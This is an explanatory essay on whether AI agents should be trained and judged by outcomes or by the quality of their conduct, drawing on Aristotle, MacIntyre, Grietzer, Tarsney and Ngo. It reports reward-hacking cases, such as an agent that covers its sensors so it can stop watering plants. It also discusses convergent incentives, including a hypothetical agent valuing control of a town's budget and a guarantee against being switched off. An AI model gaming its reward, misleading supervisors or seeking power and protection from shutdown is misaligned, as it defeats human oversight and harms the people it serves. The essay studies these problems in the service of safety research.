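# Must economically valuable AI work be judged by its outcomes?

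## What is the difference between judging work by its outcome and by its performance?

Anyone who relies on another person's work has to decide how to judge it. A hospital can judge a surgeon by whether patients live, or by whether the surgeon performed each operation as a competent surgeon would have, given what the scans showed. The two judgments usually agree. When they disagree, it matters a good deal which one the hospital uses to decide the surgeon's pay, training and promotion.

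Companies that build and buy artificial intelligence (AI) also have to choose between judging work by its outcome and by its performance, because AI systems now carry out whole jobs and developers shape those systems by scoring what they do. Some researchers want these systems to follow the standards of a practice, as a good mathematician or doctor does, rather than pursue whatever result scores best. Critics answer that buyers want results, so developers will have to score results. Settling this dispute requires separating the several meanings of "judging by results".

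### Agents, rewards and proxies

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and uses such as research, software engineering, robot control and customer service. Users often set the goal in ordinary language, such as "fix this bug" or "book that flight".

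Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In policy gradient, a simple version of this, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to (R − b) ∇ log p(τ), where τ is the sequence of actions in one attempt, p(τ) is the probability the model gave to that sequence, R is the attempt's score, and b is the average score of comparable attempts. This change makes the whole sequence more probable if its score is above average and less probable if it is below.

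The score R is one number for the entire attempt, so training reinforces a foolish step in a lucky success along with the sensible steps around it. Over thousands of attempts this effect mostly cancels out because the foolish step also appears in failures, but training keeps reinforcing a trick that reliably raises the score.

Such tricks exist because developers can rarely score what they want directly, so they score a measurable proxy, such as passed tests for sound software or a user's thumbs-up for good advice. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy without doing what the developer intended. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that some change in behaviour will raise the proxy score and lower the true one, unless the proxy ranks all behaviour exactly as the true goal does or rates all behaviour the same. The theorem does not establish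 that a given training run will find such a change.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid puzzles into text tasks, each with a reward the model could observe and a hidden safety objective. Before any training on the tasks, models scored well on the reward and worse on the safety objective. Reinforcement learning on the reward then widened the gap, because models that were already fairly competent settled into a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one. The pattern held for models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The puzzles are simple and the models are small by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it harms commercial work.

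Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies this principle to reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes the problem to compression. Training reduces a complex human aim to a few numbers, and a model can exploit whatever they leave out. The survey calls this result inevitable but also describes its account as a hypothesis, and the more cautious description seems safer.

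Agents still work from proxies after training ends. A user's request is one, because it leaves out constraints the user took for granted and alternatives the user had already rejected. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also counts it as hacking when an agent satisfies the letter of a request against its intent. Every way of judging work has this problem. A supervisor who scores how careful each step looks is also relying on a proxy, since an agent can learn to look careful without being careful.

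### Three ways to judge, and a test

Work is outcome-judged when the judge assesses what happened afterwards, including whatever luck and other people contributed. It is product-judged when the judge assesses what the worker handed over, such as a program, a proof or a report, regardless of how the worker made it. It is performance-judged when the judge assesses how well the worker did the work, given what the worker could know at the time.

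"Performance" and "outcome" can cause confusion because AI researchers use them in other senses. By "performance" they usually mean a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and that score is usually based on products. Performance in the sense just defined is closer to what a critic reviews at a piano recital. In machine learning, an "outcome reward" is any training signal that depends only on the final result of an attempt. A developer who rewards an AI for producing a program that passes its tests is using an outcome reward but judging a product. Showing that agents need outcome rewards therefore doesn't show that anyone must judge them by what later happens in the world.

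A verdict is outcome-judged if different luck after the work was done could change it, even when everything the worker did and could have known stays the same.

Suppose an archer shoots well, but a gust blows the arrow off target. A tournament scorer records a miss but would have recorded a hit in still air, so the scorer is judging the outcome. A coach judging the performance would watch the archer's stance and release, and would give the same assessment with or without the gust. Since the same shot can be judged either way, "outcome-judged" describes a way of judging rather than a type of activity.

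Suppose a surgeon operates faultlessly and the patient dies of a reaction that no examination could have predicted. A review panel that judges performance asks whether the surgeon met the standard of care, so it will clear the surgeon, just as it would have if the patient had lived. The panel should also fault a surgeon who skipped a safety check, even if no harm resulted. This second requirement is more demanding, and people forget it. Everyone involved, including the panel, wanted the patient to live, but wanting a result is different from judging the worker by it. People who talk about "caring about results" often confuse the two.

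Work can also be judged by its product, which is different from both its outcome and its performance. If a program is judged by whether it passes its tests, the verdict stays the same even if the buyer goes bankrupt a week later, so luck after delivery doesn't affect it. Luck before delivery still can, because a programmer who correctly guesses how to handle an awkward case delivers the same file as one who works it out. Only someone judging the performance would count the guess against the programmer.

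Even in chess, which has no dice, a player's result depends partly on the opponent. A player in a lost position can win a full point because the opponent overlooks a checkmate. The same moves would have earned nothing against a more alert opponent. A commentator reviewing the game can call the winner's play poor without disputing the result.

Suppose a trader puts most of a fund into one currency, and an election upset doubles the currency's value. A bonus tied to the year's profit is based on outcome, so it rewards luck as much as the trader's judgment. A risk manager who looks at the size of the bet and the evidence behind it is judging performance, and would reach the same verdict whoever won the election. Twenty years of profits would be more informative than one, since luck tends to even out. An investor who reads that long record as evidence of how well the trader trades is still judging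 performance, and would drop the good opinion on learning that one fluke produced all the gains. A partner who has contracted for a share of the profits is judging by outcome, and would take the share even then.

### Archers, doctors and pilots

Aristotle drew a related distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics* between making and doing. Making has an end beyond itself, as building has the house, while good action is its own end. He quotes the poet Agathon on craft's closeness to luck: "art loves chance and chance loves art". A few chapters later he considers someone who arrives at the right thing to do from a false premise, and refuses to call this good deliberation. This applies the luck test to a case of good luck. He also denies that skilful calculation towards a bad end is good deliberation, so sound procedure alone was not his standard. For crafts, he is closer to judging by the product. The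 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* explains that, for him, the value of making lies in the thing made.

The example of the archer comes from the Stoics, who held that virtue is the only true good. In *De Finibus*, Cicero has the Stoic Cato describe a man trying to hit a mark with a spear or an arrow. The man's ultimate end is to do all he can to aim straight, while hitting the mark is something "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". Cato adds that virtuous acts are right from the moment they begin, whether or not they succeed. The archer still needs a mark, because he can't aim well without something to aim at.

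Cato would object to applying this directly to skilled work. He says that wisdom is more like acting and dancing, whose ends lie within the exercise of the art, than like medicine and seamanship, whose ends lie outside it. On his account, the end of a surgeon's work lies outside the operation itself.

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later commentator on Aristotle, offers a better precedent for the surgeon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished medicine's goal, the cure, from its task, which is to try everything possible to achieve the cure. A doctor can complete the task and still miss the goal, because chance can prevent the cure. In carpentry, by contrast, a carpenter who has the materials and tools and does everything the craft prescribes gets a house, so a failed house means that somebody made a mistake.

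Greek writers called arts with uncertain outcomes "stochastic", from a word for aiming at a target. A treatise attributed to the physician Galen, discussed in Di Piazza's *The Uncertainty of Medicine* (2016), counts medicine, rhetoric, captaining a ship and archery as stochastic, but not carpentry, shipbuilding or architecture. Di Piazza explains that builders work with numbers and measures, whereas a doctor applies general rules to bodies that differ. In Galen's example, a doctor may know for certain which drug a patient needs but still have to guess the dose.

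The three ways of judging lead to similar conclusions when the worker controls the result, and differ more as chance and other people play a larger part. You can learn nearly everything about the quality of carpentry by looking at the finished house. But if you judge navigation only by which ships arrive, you will sometimes punish the better captain, because arrival also depends on luck.

The ancient doctrine partly served physicians' own interests. They faced accusations of dilettantism, and Di Piazza notes that the idea of a stochastic art served to explain their failures. Judging work by its performance can always hide incompetence in this way, particularly when only fellow practitioners can tell good work from bad. The ancient safeguard was Aristotle's phrase "for the most part". A stochastic art may miss its goal on a given day, but it must usually succeed to count as an art.

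### Where the categories blur

Judging work by its performance includes asking whether the worker considered the likely consequences, but it leaves out information that arrived later. A surgeon who never considered the risk of bleeding has performed badly even if nobody bled. Ought, a research organisation that has worked on AI for reviewing scientific literature, illustrates the difference with an AI adviser on business decisions. The adviser could be trained on business returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. It could instead be trained to imitate decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, after thorough study. That supervisor may still focus on profit. Ought also describes a mixture, in which a statistical predictor of long-term results picks among options the supervisor finds about equally good. Ought expects most real systems to be mixtures.

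Sometimes people can judge work only by predicting whether it will succeed. In another of Ought's examples, engineers had no record of earlier telescopes like the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well.

The standard for judging a performance can also include winning. Aristotle opens the *Ethics* by naming health as the end of medicine, victory as the end of war and wealth as the end of household management, and it is hard to say what good generalship is without mentioning victory. A chess move is strong because it improves the chance of winning, so a commentator can call it strong even if the player went on to lose. In business, performance and outcome are harder to separate, because wealth is both what the good manager aims at and the result recorded in the accounts.

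A worker can approach a task differently from how a judge evaluates it. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, contrasts acting to bring something about with acting for the sake of a value. Someone who knocks before entering a friend's room is usually respecting the friend's privacy by knocking, rather than trying to increase the amount of privacy in the world. Similarly, a mathematician may check a lemma because doing so is part of proving a theorem, while the university counts publications. Conversely, an archer may think only of the target while the coach grades only the release.

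### Four points of judgement

People judge work at several points, and they need not use the same standard at each. A surgeon may be paid a fixed salary, learn from a senior colleague who corrects every stitch, get a job because of a low death rate, and change technique after patients in a large trial do better with another. There is therefore no single answer to whether surgery is judged by its outcomes. For AI agents, the corresponding points are paying for the work, training the agent, choosing among agents, and revising the standard.

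Suppose a shop pays for a customer-service agent only when a complaint ends with a satisfied customer. The shop is judging the work by its outcome, but its payment goes to the developer and doesn't change the model's parameters. The payment gives the developer a reason to want satisfied customers, but the developer can still train the agent on either customer satisfaction or a supervisor's view of how well it handled each conversation. The critics' case depends on the step from paying for outcomes to training on them.

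A developer can mix the two standards even in training, where a score directly shapes what the agent is disposed to do. Ought cites WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. Its design divides the work into steps a person would recognise, but the system learns its search strategies from how highly people rate the final answers.

Outcomes have less influence when a developer uses them to choose among agents than when it trains agents on them. A developer might train fifty versions of an agent purely on how well they carry out their work, then release the version that earned the most in a trial. That single choice carries less than six bits of information, while a long training run can feed back a score after each of a vast number of attempts. If the developer builds fifty new versions from the winner and keeps repeating the process, selection gradually becomes a slow form of training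 on outcomes.

People revising the standard have to consider outcomes at some point, or they would never learn that one of its rules kills patients. A hospital that sees deaths cluster around a procedure can change the procedure for everyone and still clear the surgeons who followed the old one properly. Automating this revision is risky. According to Ought, when builders divide a task into sensible parts and then adjust every part to raise one overall metric, soon nobody can say what any part does on its own. A hospital avoids this as long as somebody has to explain why the new procedure should work, and the committee can reject it if the only argument for it is that the metric rose.

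## Why would the way its work is judged affect an AI's safety?

A hospital that judges surgeons only by patient death rates gives them a reason to turn away the sickest patients. A surgeon can do only so much to improve a statistic, but a very capable AI agent could do far more to achieve its goal, including using methods nobody had thought to forbid. Practice-based proposals would have the standards of a practice govern an AI's choices. Their supporters hope these standards would make an agent reject many of those methods.

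### Convergent incentives

Suppose an agent's only aim is for a certain town to have clean water on 31 December, and routine repairs alone give it a 60% chance of succeeding. Better pumps would raise the chance to 70%, control of the town's whole budget to 80%, and a guarantee that nobody can switch the agent off before the deadline to 85%. If only the end state counts, each of these is worth the probability it adds, so control of the budget is worth twice as much as the pumps, and the guarantee is worth more still. Whether the council agreed to hand over its budget doesn't affect the calculation unless its consent is part of the end state.

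If the aim were a first-rate town orchestra instead, the pumps would drop off the list, but the budget and the guarantee would stay. A convergent incentive is a reason to want such things that arises under almost any goal about the state of the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition from 2012, under which a convergent means is one that raises the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates are survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and protection of one's goals from tampering.

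Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a decision-theoretic reason to expect this. He describes an agent's position by the set of gambles open to it, where a gamble is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The position t is worth as much to the agent as the best gamble in its set L(t):

u(t) = max u(l), taken over every gamble l in L(t)

On this account, having more power means having more gambles to choose from. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse with more power, whatever it wants, because it can still choose any gamble it had before.

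In most real choices, however, neither position offers all the options of the other. One case in Tarsney's proof has four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position, because ruling out the bad outcome makes a good result certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Even if we assume an agent will seek power, we can't predict which position it will choose without knowing what it wants. Near-absolute power is different because it gives an agent access to nearly every gamble. Tarsney expects most agents of this kind to find it tempting if they have a good chance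 of getting it, unless pursuing it has very serious downsides or their prospects are already excellent. Among many strong rivals, where no agent can hope for near-absolute power, he thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

Others are more sceptical. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving those desires, but according to Tarsney he doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals. Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily do what would help it achieve its goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even an agent that did seek some power would still be far from seeking enough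 to disempower humanity, which the catastrophic version of the argument requires.

The bank example is a good objection to the claim that every intelligent agent will grab power. It also comes close to the practice-based proposal. Thorstad holds back partly because he cares how he gets his money, whereas an agent that values only end states doesn't care how it reaches them.

### From the score to the agent's aims

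An agent judged by its results may not come to want those results. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Training on performance could also produce an agent that values some incidental feature of good work.

How work is scored does affect which habits an agent learns, though. Training on results reinforces any trick that reliably works, and misleading a supervisor can be one. A judge who scores how the agent did the work can mark down a misleading attempt, if the judge notices it. Such a judge might also catch the behavior in two of Thorstad's examples, since nobody watching would have called it good work. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was meant to stack a red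 block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, so it turned the block on end and let it fall.

Thorstad doubts that systems built on language models would make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood what a person giving that order would want, but weaker evidence about what a model does after long training on a score. In the grid-puzzle experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward and the hidden safety objective.

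### Goods inside and outside a practice

The idea of a practice comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), he imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is the only reason to play, the child "has no reason not to cheat and every reason to cheat", as long as the cheating works. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will come to care about things only chess can offer, such as its particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. After that, a child who cheats loses the things he or she now plays for.

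For a child who plays chess to get candy, the candy is an external good. It comes with the game only by circumstance, and the child could get it in other ways. For adults, the external goods are money, status and power. The internal goods of chess are available only through chess or very similar games, and MacIntyre thinks that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods competently. In painting, he counts the excellence of both the painter's performance and the portrait as internal goods, so the standards of a practice can cover the product as well as the way of working.

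MacIntyre defines a practice narrowly, as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, where people who try to meet those standards extend both their abilities and their idea of what is worth achieving. Chess, architecture, farming and physics qualify, but bricklaying and planting turnips don't. Much of the work that companies would like to hand to AI, such as entering invoices, looks more like planting turnips, though it may belong to a larger practice such as accountancy.

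Practices are relevant to convergent incentives because they have no fixed end state to maximise. MacIntyre writes that neither painting nor physics has a goal settled for all time, since practitioners revise their goals as the work develops. Internal goods also give people less to fight over. The more power or fame one person has, the less is left for others, whereas J. M. W. Turner's transformation of seascape painting benefited everyone who cared about painting.

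But practices can't do without external goods. Physics needs laboratories and medicine needs hospitals. MacIntyre says that such institutions must acquire money and power, and that their pursuit of these always threatens the practice they support. He thinks the members of a practice can protect it only if they are just, courageous and truthful. But he allows that a great violinist may be vicious and rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice going. So training an AI to be an excellent mathematician might not make it trustworthy in anything else.

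### Grietzer's formula

The writer Peli Grietzer turned these ideas into a proposal for AI, first in a 2023 post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, and then at greater length in a 2026 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*. His formula is "promote x x-ingly", as in promoting science scientifically or peace peacefully. A mathematician who follows it cares about the future of mathematics and hopes that her theorem will lead to others. But she tries to influence that future only by doing good mathematics, so she wouldn't bribe a journal editor.

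Grietzer compares two communities of scientists. In one, people spread what they believe to be true mainly by submitting research. In the other, they also use propaganda, fraud, threats and bribery. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's claim that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would end up in the second community. Together they would wreck the process of finding the truth, even if every one of them sincerely wanted people to believe it.

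The formula suits only some values of x. Excellent acts must tend to produce the conditions for more excellence, a requirement Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. His model is mathematics, and he draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good work in the field. A good proof gives other people tools and questions, so a mathematician who does the best mathematics she can is also, roughly, doing as much for future mathematics as any mathematical act could. The claim is limited to mathematical acts because robbing a bank to endow a professorship might do more. Even among mathematical acts there are exceptions. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give $100 billion to research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. Such cases have to be rare, because if good work usually left a field worse off, an agent would constantly have to choose between doing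 x well and promoting it.

### The formula as a utility function

A commenter on the 2023 post called the idea meaningless or tautological and asked for a formal definition. Grietzer pointed to the one he had already given. The agent rates each possible act for its quality, which might be its honesty or its mathematical merit, and then adds two terms:

U(a) = f(quality of act a) + g(expected total quality of the agent's later acts, given a)

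Both f and g have upper limits, and g's is lower. Grietzer gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that f counts quality up to 10, g counts future quality up to 3, and neither goes below zero. The agent has to report on a project that went badly.

| Act | Quality now | Future quality | Total with caps | Total without caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 9 | 1.5 | 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 | 10.5 |
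| Deceptive report that wins the agent vast influence | 1 | 1,000 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1,001 |
| Honest but brief report that frees time to improve record-keeping | 8 | 40 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 48 |

Without caps, the agent deceives, perhaps for the sake of honesty, because it expects to use its new influence for a thousand honest acts. Adding caps moves the deceptive report to last place. The future term can then add at most 3, so no promised payoff, however large, can make the agent give up more than 3 points of quality now. The agent will still make small sacrifices for the future, as the brief report shows, and Grietzer intends that.

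The commenter still objected that longer sentences don't remove the circularity, and the objection has some merit. The function specifies how an agent should weigh honesty now against honesty later, but it takes the honesty rating as given. If a rater mistakenly gave the deceptive report 7.6 instead of 1, its capped total would be 10.6, and it would beat the full honest report. The cap also applies to each act separately. An agent that can always reach the future cap by cutting a small corner will prefer an act rated 7, for a total of 10, to one rated 9 that adds only half a point of future quality. A bad plan could therefore pass if it were split into small steps. Later steps would lower the total that g measures, but not necessarily below the cap.

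Grietzer is himself unsure where one act ends and another begins. He asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it opens a programming console or "harvests Earth for compute". He suspects that mathematics has natural boundaries that exclude the last of these, but he calls the prospects "good, but not simple". If gathering computing power counts as part of writing an excellent proof, the practice itself again gives the AI an incentive to acquire resources. If it doesn't, some other standard has to govern it, because the AI still needs computers to write proofs.

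Grietzer suggests that support work has its own standards, just as a couples therapist's work differs from the couple's relationship. But he notes that a therapist AI on Mars might care for its clients impeccably while stripping the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist. In his view, virtues that apply to every activity, such as kindness, honesty and respect, rule this out. With these virtues added, much of the safety comes from the agent's general decency, and only some of it from being good at mathematics or therapy.

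### Would such an agent still seek power?

A small error in training may do less harm when developers are trying to give an AI virtues than when they are trying to give it a goal. If they try to build an agent that maximises human flourishing and get the goal slightly wrong, the best way to achieve the wrong goal may still begin with taking control. An AI trained to be a loyal friend might learn a slightly wrong version of loyalty and be tiresome as a result, but it's hard to see why being that sort of friend would require taking control.

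One reply is that power helps with virtue as it helps with everything else, but this applies to maximising equality in the world rather than to treating people as equals. An agent maximising equality could conquer everyone and then enforce it, whereas an agent that treats people as equals can't begin by conquering them. Respecting a friend's privacy differs in the same way from increasing the amount of privacy in the world, as discussed earlier. Grietzer's function mostly favours respecting a value, though its future term gives a little weight to increasing the amount of it.

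Tarsney raises a harder problem. He accepts that an agent might have preferences about its own acts, including an aversion to seeking power, but if we know nothing about those preferences, an attraction to seeking power is just as likely. The proposal therefore needs a reason to think that the standards of conduct an AI acquires will count against grabbing power. MacIntyre's claim that practices depend on honesty and justice is one such reason. Thorstad offers another. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of models, most ways of shuffling an agent's values among outcomes favour keeping its options open. Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing and few ways to help her, but a decently raised person wouldn't become more likely to harm her if there were more ways to do it.

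The difficulty of the task also matters. Even an agent that cares most about being a good friend has to plan towards a goal when it organises a birthday party. A party takes little power to organise, but extra power is useful at almost every step of a task that is extremely hard or can always be done better, such as earning as much money as possible. Planning for such a task therefore brings back the incentive to seek power. The natural reply is that the agent's virtue limits its means as well as its choice of task, so a good friend wouldn't coerce the caterer. That reply works only if the agent applies its standard to every step of the planning, not just to the choice of task. This may be the most serious objection for commercial AI, since much of the work companies hope to automate is hard and open-ended.

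Critics also complain that virtue offers no general procedure for choosing. A goal-seeker predicts the consequences of each option and takes the best, and greater intelligence improves the predictions whatever the goal. A programmer writing rules for how a loyal friend acts would need another rule for every new situation. Defenders appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for good judgment about what to do, which includes foreseeing consequences and improves with intelligence. Critics can fairly answer that this names the ability without explaining it. Grietzer's function supplies a procedure, but relies on an outside judge to rate the acts, which is the hard part. That would have been fatal when programmers wrote every rule by hand, but is less so now that a language model can give a usable opinion on whether a letter is honest.

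In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an AI with values about outcomes has an incentive to acquire power in order to pursue them. Even if its values are good, this sets it against people who don't share them, people who disagree about how to pursue them, and people who don't trust it to keep to them once it has power. Ngo thinks strict rules are safer but too rigid, and that an obedient AI will do whatever harm its user orders. He would prefer an AI with virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness. For example, an honest AI tries to make sure people have understood, while one that only follows a rule against lying can still mislead them.

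He concedes that virtues give an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training worked. One commenter on Ngo's post asked whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was unshakably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, since people care about whether planes crash. Another replied that an AI whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Both regulators are caricatures. People want a regulator who prevents crashes but won't use every available means to do it. A regulator who ignored a rule's likely consequences would also be doing the job badly by the standard set out in the previous section.

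### What training would have to achieve

Another of Ngo's commenters suspects that reinforcement learning is almost inherently corrosive to virtue, because it wears down any inclination to resist temptation. Grietzer is more hopeful, on certain conditions. He imagines a training scheme in which a rating model, probably built on a language model, scores each act for its quality, and the total reward levels off as it grows. For "promote x x-ingly" to be a workable target, four things would have to be true:

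1. Rewarding high-quality acts in familiar situations makes high-quality acts more likely in new ones.
2. Where good work needs resources, and doing it means passing up more general forms of power, good work must usually build the resources it needs. An aspiring actor could become President of the United States first and then have great directors calling. She could also start in a regional theatre and let each good performance lead to a better part.
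3. For every capability that training must reward to make the AI effective, quality and that capability can keep improving together.
4. Successful training yields a model that can help build a better rater, one that human experts think captures the quality more accurately, and developers can repeat the process.

The first two conditions were already in the 2023 post. Its third was that the trait must keep developing and not be displaced by the agent's other dispositions, which Grietzer thought would follow from the first two. Harmony with capabilities training appeared only in a footnote. By 2026 it had become a separate condition, and it is the one most vulnerable to buyers' demands.

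Grietzer states the condition in terms of Pareto improvements, changes that make something better and nothing worse. There must be an unlimited path of such improvements in quality and capability together, each a small step from the last. In his example, the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a nice manager can still become more effective without becoming less nice, because there are so many techniques of nice management to learn.

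The condition can hold even if ruthless managers get more done than nice ones. Suppose a nice manager's team finishes 60 projects a year and a ruthless manager's team finishes 80. The condition holds if the nice manager can get to 65 and then 70 by planning better, and can always find another such step. But a developer comparing the two managers today would still see that the ruthless one's team finishes more projects. Training also might not follow this path of small improvements, even if it exists. Training that makes small adjustments to an already nice agent might well stay on the path, while training that tries out very different strategies could find the ruthless one and reinforce it.

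Buyers influence which capabilities training has to reward. If they want programs that work, training can probably make an AI's engineering both more careful and more effective for a long time. If they want signed contracts, an honest sales agent can also improve for a while by learning the product and listening to customers. But at some point it may only be able to get more signatures by misleading someone, and a score that counts signatures will reward that just as it rewarded the honest improvements.

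## What is the argument that commercial demand forces outcome judging?

A developer doesn't have to score a sales agent by the number of contracts it gets signed. It could score how honestly and skilfully the agent deals with each customer, whether or not the customer signs. Critics of practice-based proposals think commercial pressure will prevent this. Their argument has six steps:

1. Buyers want results.
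2. They therefore pay for AI agents, and choose among them, by results.
3. The most valuable tasks offer no other adequate standard.
4. Developers must therefore reward results in training.
5. Competition removes developers who don't.
6. Agents that learn this way acquire the convergent incentives that practice-based proposals aim to avoid.

One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* argues that an AI committed to honesty and fair play is at a disadvantage against one that will do whatever achieves its goals. The commenter was writing about competition between AIs, but the same reasoning applies to competition between developers if buyers prefer the ruthless product.

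During the argument, the meaning of "results" can shift between a product and its later effects on the world. A shopkeeper who wants bigger profits may pay for a stock-control program once it passes agreed tests, and the developer may train its agent on similar tests. Both are then judging the product rather than its effect on profits. This kind of training gives the agent no obvious reason to care about the shop's profits, let alone to seek power to raise them. To reach the argument's last step, critics have to show either that developers will reward what happens in the world afterwards, or that rewarding products is enough to give an agent aims about the world.

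### How strong is the conclusion?

The claim that developers "must" judge AI work by its outcomes comes in three strengths. On the strict version, no other way of judging can produce an agent that does commercially valuable work, however much the developer spends. A single agent that buyers pay for, and that its developer trained and selected without using outcomes, would refute this. Failed attempts to build such an agent support the strict version only weakly, since the next attempt might succeed, unless someone can explain why they all must fail.

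According to the cost version of the argument, developers can avoid outcome judging, but their agents will be less able or more expensive. The natural test is to train two agents from the same model on the same budget, one on outcomes and one on performance, and compare them on work that buyers want. If there is no gap between them, the cost version is wrong. The size of any gap matters a great deal, because buyers might accept an agent that finishes 5% fewer jobs in exchange for fewer nasty surprises, but few would accept one that finishes half as many.

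The partial version of the argument holds that outcome judging is unavoidable only for some tasks, so it has to be tested task by task. One useful check is whether experienced practitioners can tell which work will succeed before anyone knows the result. If they can, a developer could use their judgment in training, but if they do no better than chance, an agent would learn very little about succeeding from scores for performance. The partial version would be wrong if practitioners could predict success for every valuable task, or for none.

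### Wanting a result and judging by it

Even a patient who cares only about getting well can be better off judging the doctor by the standard of care than by whether they recover. Suppose a good doctor cures 80% of patients with some illness, a poor doctor cures 60%, and your doctor is equally likely to be either. If you recover, the chance that your doctor is a good one rises only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose a reviewer who reads the doctor's notes can tell good doctors from poor ones nine times out of ten. A favourable review raises the chance from 50% to 90%.

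Critics can reply that this patient relies on the doctor's conduct only because better data is lacking. After 100 patients, the cure rate alone would distinguish the two doctors about 99 times in 100, making it a better guide than the reviewer. On this view, buyers rely on conduct where results are hard to observe or to attribute to one worker, and they will stop once they can measure results. AI agents make measuring easier, because one model may handle 100,000 complaints in a month while the shop records how each one ended. But if the developer uses that record as a training score, training will reinforce any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it is skilful.

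The reply is convincing for frequent, visible results such as settled complaints, but weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a careless driver crashes once in 10,000 trips and a careful one once in 100,000. After 1,000 trips, the careless driver still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, so a bus company that waited for results would learn little. The company does better to dismiss a driver who turns up drunk, even if all of that driver's trips so far have ended safely.

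Buyers also care about some conduct for its own sake. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation works, and better measurement of health wouldn't change that. If consent counts as one of the results the patient wants, then "results" includes how the surgeon did the work, and the argument no longer shows that buyers must ignore how work is done.

### When the outcome comes too late

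Some valuable tasks can't practically be judged by their outcomes. Ought wrote in 2022 that gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for tasks such as forecasting the effects of vaccines over decades, making policy, planning for an institution, and research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A developer can't wait 30 years to score thousands of training attempts at a forecast, but can quickly find out whether people kept watching a video or whether a short conversation changed someone's mind. If outcomes are the only standard developers know how to use, AI may become very persuasive long before it becomes good at long-range planning.

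Ought proposes instead to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and to have people demonstrate or grade each piece. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, an AI could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Archaeologists already trust conclusions by judging the steps behind them. They can't go back to check when the first stone tools were made, so they estimate the age from the surrounding sediment, where iron-bearing minerals record the Earth's magnetic polarity at the time.

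This is a strong objection to the premise that valuable tasks offer no other adequate standard, but the alternative standard may still be a poor one. If nobody sees how 30-year forecasts turn out, it's hard to learn which forecasting methods work, and graders may reward whatever sounds thorough. A developer might also train on substitutes, such as 30-day forecasts, and hope that the skill carries over. And plenty of lucrative work, such as selling, trading and customer service, gives quick results. Ought's objection therefore counts against the strict version of the conclusion but is compatible with the partial one.

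### Do hard tasks need an agent that pursues outcomes?

Even if buyers were happy to judge conduct, the tasks themselves might require an agent that pursues outcomes. Reasoning about an outcome is different from wanting it, and both are different from being judged by it. A chess player can calculate ten moves ahead while a coach grades only the quality of the calculation. A consultant can work out how a client might double its sales without caring whether it does. Hard tasks require reasoning about outcomes, and practice-based proposals allow it. Convergent incentives come from wanting outcomes, so the dispute is over whether an agent that reasons about outcomes very well will also want particular ones.

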